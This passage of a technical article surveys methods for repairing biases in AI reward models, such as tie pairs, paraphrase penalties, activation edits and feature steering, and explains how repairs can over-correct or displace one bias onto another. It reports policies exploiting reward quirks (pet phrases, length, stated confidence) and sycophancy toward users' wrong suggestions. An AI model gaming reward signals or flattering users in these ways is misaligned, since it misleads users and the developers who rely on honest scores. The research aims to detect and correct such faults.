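The loss on a tied pair is smallest when d, the difference between the two scores, is zero. Its gradient pushes d towards zero with strength σ(d) − ½, which is only 0.06 for a bonus of 0.25. For an ordinary preference pair whose two responses have equal scores, the gradient has strength 0.5, about eight times as much. A developer may therefore need to use many ties, or give them extra weight, to remove a small bonus.

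*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that uses ties and doesn't require a list of unwanted features. A language model identifies the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them, which produces pairs with a winner. To make ties, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question, so neither is useful and differences in style shouldn't matter. A Bradley–Terry reward model built on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma and trained this way reached 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training and 83.5% for an earlier data-augmentation method.

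However, Crome might not correct a preference for a stock phrase. A reward model could learn that "Hope this helps!" adds nothing to a useless answer but still reward it after a useful one. A developer who already knows the phrase can instead label matched pairs as ties.

Paraphrases are another source of ties. *reWordBench* first measures the problem by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench, most of which should not change which response is better. Some add quotation marks or typos, some paraphrase the text, and others rewrite code without changing what it does. Leading reward models lost accuracy throughout, sometimes falling below 50%. In RewardBench's maths questions, for instance, every correct response puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

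The proposed repair adds a penalty for scoring a response y and its paraphrase y′ differently. If s is the human rating, the quantity to minimise is

(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(y′))²

with α set to 10. These are the results on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with subtle differences between responses:

| Training | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on transformed text | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
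| Ordinary | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 points |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 points |
| Penalty for unequal scores | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 points |

The drop in accuracy roughly halved, but slightly more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text. The researchers argue that quirks of the test had inflated the original accuracy, and results in the maths format support this. The drop caused by paraphrasing itself fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on Chat Hard, which is more worrying for lexical repair. Srivastava and colleagues also object that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and requiring equal scores then trains the reward model to ignore a real difference.

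### Changing the model without retraining

Most reward models calculate the score in their last step as a weighted sum, w · h + b, where h is the list of numbers representing the prompt and response. A researcher can estimate the direction in which a feature moves h, then remove that direction.

For example, suppose h has only two numbers and the weights are 0.25 and 1. Adding a phrase changes h by (1, 0), which raises the score by 0.25. Setting the first number to zero in every representation removes this bonus. But if a friendlier tone changes h by (0.8, 0.6), the edit also cuts the reward for friendliness from 0.8 to 0.6. The method avoids this side effect only if the feature's direction is nearly orthogonal to the directions of qualities the model should reward.

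*One Bias After Another* comes close to repairing a stock phrase in this way. It compared answers starting with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the same answers starting with "The answer is", and removed the average difference in h. Before the edit, hedging the correct answer lowered the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6%. The edit reduced this drop in all five, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Similar edits reduced biases about length and, in some models, about an answer's position in a list.

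The researchers couldn't reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with users' wrong suggestions, without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. They considered the preference for particular chatbots' styles similarly hard to remove, because style is entangled with content. A pet phrase is part of a chatbot's style, so removing the phrase's direction might leave much of the preference behind.

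*BiasReducer* changes the weights w and leaves h unchanged. It prepares a separate correction for each attribute, such as length or confidence, and makes each one as strong as it can without lowering accuracy too much on held-out pairs. For each new dataset, it applies the corrections for the attributes that seem to influence the scores most. Averaged over five reward models, its best version improved accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, where the better response is the plainer one, and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. Retraining the same models on edited pairs improved accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard by only 2.0 points.

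*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to a lexical audit. They generated 500 pairs with the same text in Markdown and in plain form, and used sparse autoencoders to find the ten internal features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Setting those features to zero raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. An auditor could reuse matched pairs for a phrase in the same way. But passing a layer's activity through the autoencoder changed scores by about 0.65 to 1.14 even when no features were suppressed. Whether that is large depends on the reward model's scale, but it could easily obscure a bonus of 0.25. The repair therefore needs its own placebo that reconstructs the activity without suppressing anything.

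Smaller edits may have less effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* finds the neurons that track features such as exclamation marks and sets them to their median values. The method altered 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and 0.085% in another. On pairs where the better response had fewer exclamation marks, accuracy stayed at 85.6% in the first model and rose from 71.1% to 72.2% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that the method may be less effective for biases spread widely through the model.

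### Over-correction

The same paper shows how a repair can look successful while reversing the bias. RM-Bench has an easy part, in which the better response is also the more elaborately styled one, and a hard part, in which it is the plainer one. These are the accuracies of FsfairX:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
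| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the estimated effect of length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixing neurons at their medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

In the third row, the score rises 30 points on the hard part and falls 29 on the easy part. The hard part alone would make the correction look very successful. BiasReducer's largest average gain, 18.0 points, can mislead in the same way, because it comes from Arena-StyleConflict, where always choosing the shorter response would earn a perfect score.

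Developers have made this mistake. *One Bias After Another* found that several newer reward models, trained on data curated to prevent a preference for long answers, penalise length so much that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Penalizing a single word is riskiest when the word is sometimes the right one, as "frog" usually was in OpenAI's data. Suppose that 90% of a policy's answers about pond animals mention frogs, and that a developer deducts 0.25 for the word. If β is 0.05 and the word is otherwise unrelated to reward, the share falls to about 6% under the formula for the ideal policy. To avoid this, the repair data should include prompts on which the word belongs, and each pair's label should follow the reference standard: a loss where judges dislike the word, a tie where they are indifferent, and a win where they want it.

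### Displacement

Removing one bonus can also make another phrase more common. In the earlier example, with bonuses of 0.25 for "Hope this helps!" and 0.20 for "Good luck with it!", the ideal policy used the phrases in 37% and 14% of its responses. If the developer removes only the first bonus, the first phrase falls to 0.4% but the second rises to about 22%. Their combined rate still falls by more than half, so the repair is worthwhile, but users will notice the second phrase more often.

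The replacement can be a different behavior rather than a synonym. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy with a penalty for every token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty probably discouraged hedging, which takes extra words. In the neuron study, a length penalty on one reward model led to a policy that used 0.66 exclamation marks per response instead of 0.50, but the same penalty on another reward model had no such effect.

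Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from displacement or over-correction, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The same repaired reward model can improve one policy and push another that starts with different tendencies towards a new fault. None of the 30 published works on such repairs that they surveyed reported enough to rule this out. They propose comparing a policy's outputs under the original and repaired reward models, while tracking features other than the one under repair.

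### The second audit

A developer should plan the second audit before starting the repair, because it needs prompts that the repair has never used. The split has to be by prompt: if two responses to one prompt end up on different sides, the reward model may do well on the second because it has trained on the first. The test should include several kinds of material:

| Test material | Problem it can reveal |
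| --- | --- |
| The repaired phrase in responses to new prompts | The repair works only on its training pairs |
| Related phrases left out of the repair | The reward model still favours the general style |
| Prompts on which the wording belongs | Over-correction |
| Unedited pairs with human choices | Loss of general accuracy |
| Responses selected from at least two policies by best-of-n | Displacement to other words or habits |

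The test edits should also come from a different source than the repair edits. If GPT-4o rewrote every losing response in the repair data, the reward model may have learned to penalise GPT-4o's tidying along with the phrase. A test with the same kind of rewrites could make the repair look better than it is. Inserting the phrase with a program, or using another rewriter, guards against this. Retraining a second copy of the reward model on an equal number of ordinary pairs, as in He and colleagues' control, shows how much of the improvement came from extra training alone.

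For the unedited pairs, the most informative count is how many rankings changed in each direction. Suppose that among 2,000 pairs the repair corrects 60 rankings and reverses 80 that were correct, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. If gains and losses were equally likely, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √140, or about 12, so a net loss of 20 is suggestive but could be chance. Comparing two separate accuracy figures would make the loss harder to detect, because each has a margin of error of about two points.

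The auditor should also check the scale of the scores. If the phrase's bonus falls from 0.25 to 0.10, but the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt falls from 1.0 to 0.4, the bonus is still a quarter of a standard deviation. A developer who rescales rewards for each prompt before training would gain nothing from the correction.

If a reward model fails the audit, the developer will probably repair it again. Each time the developer adjusts the method in response to the test results, the test pairs become less independent of the repair, even if the reward model never trains on them. The developer therefore needs to reserve one set of prompts and phrases and use it only once, on the version that will train the policy.
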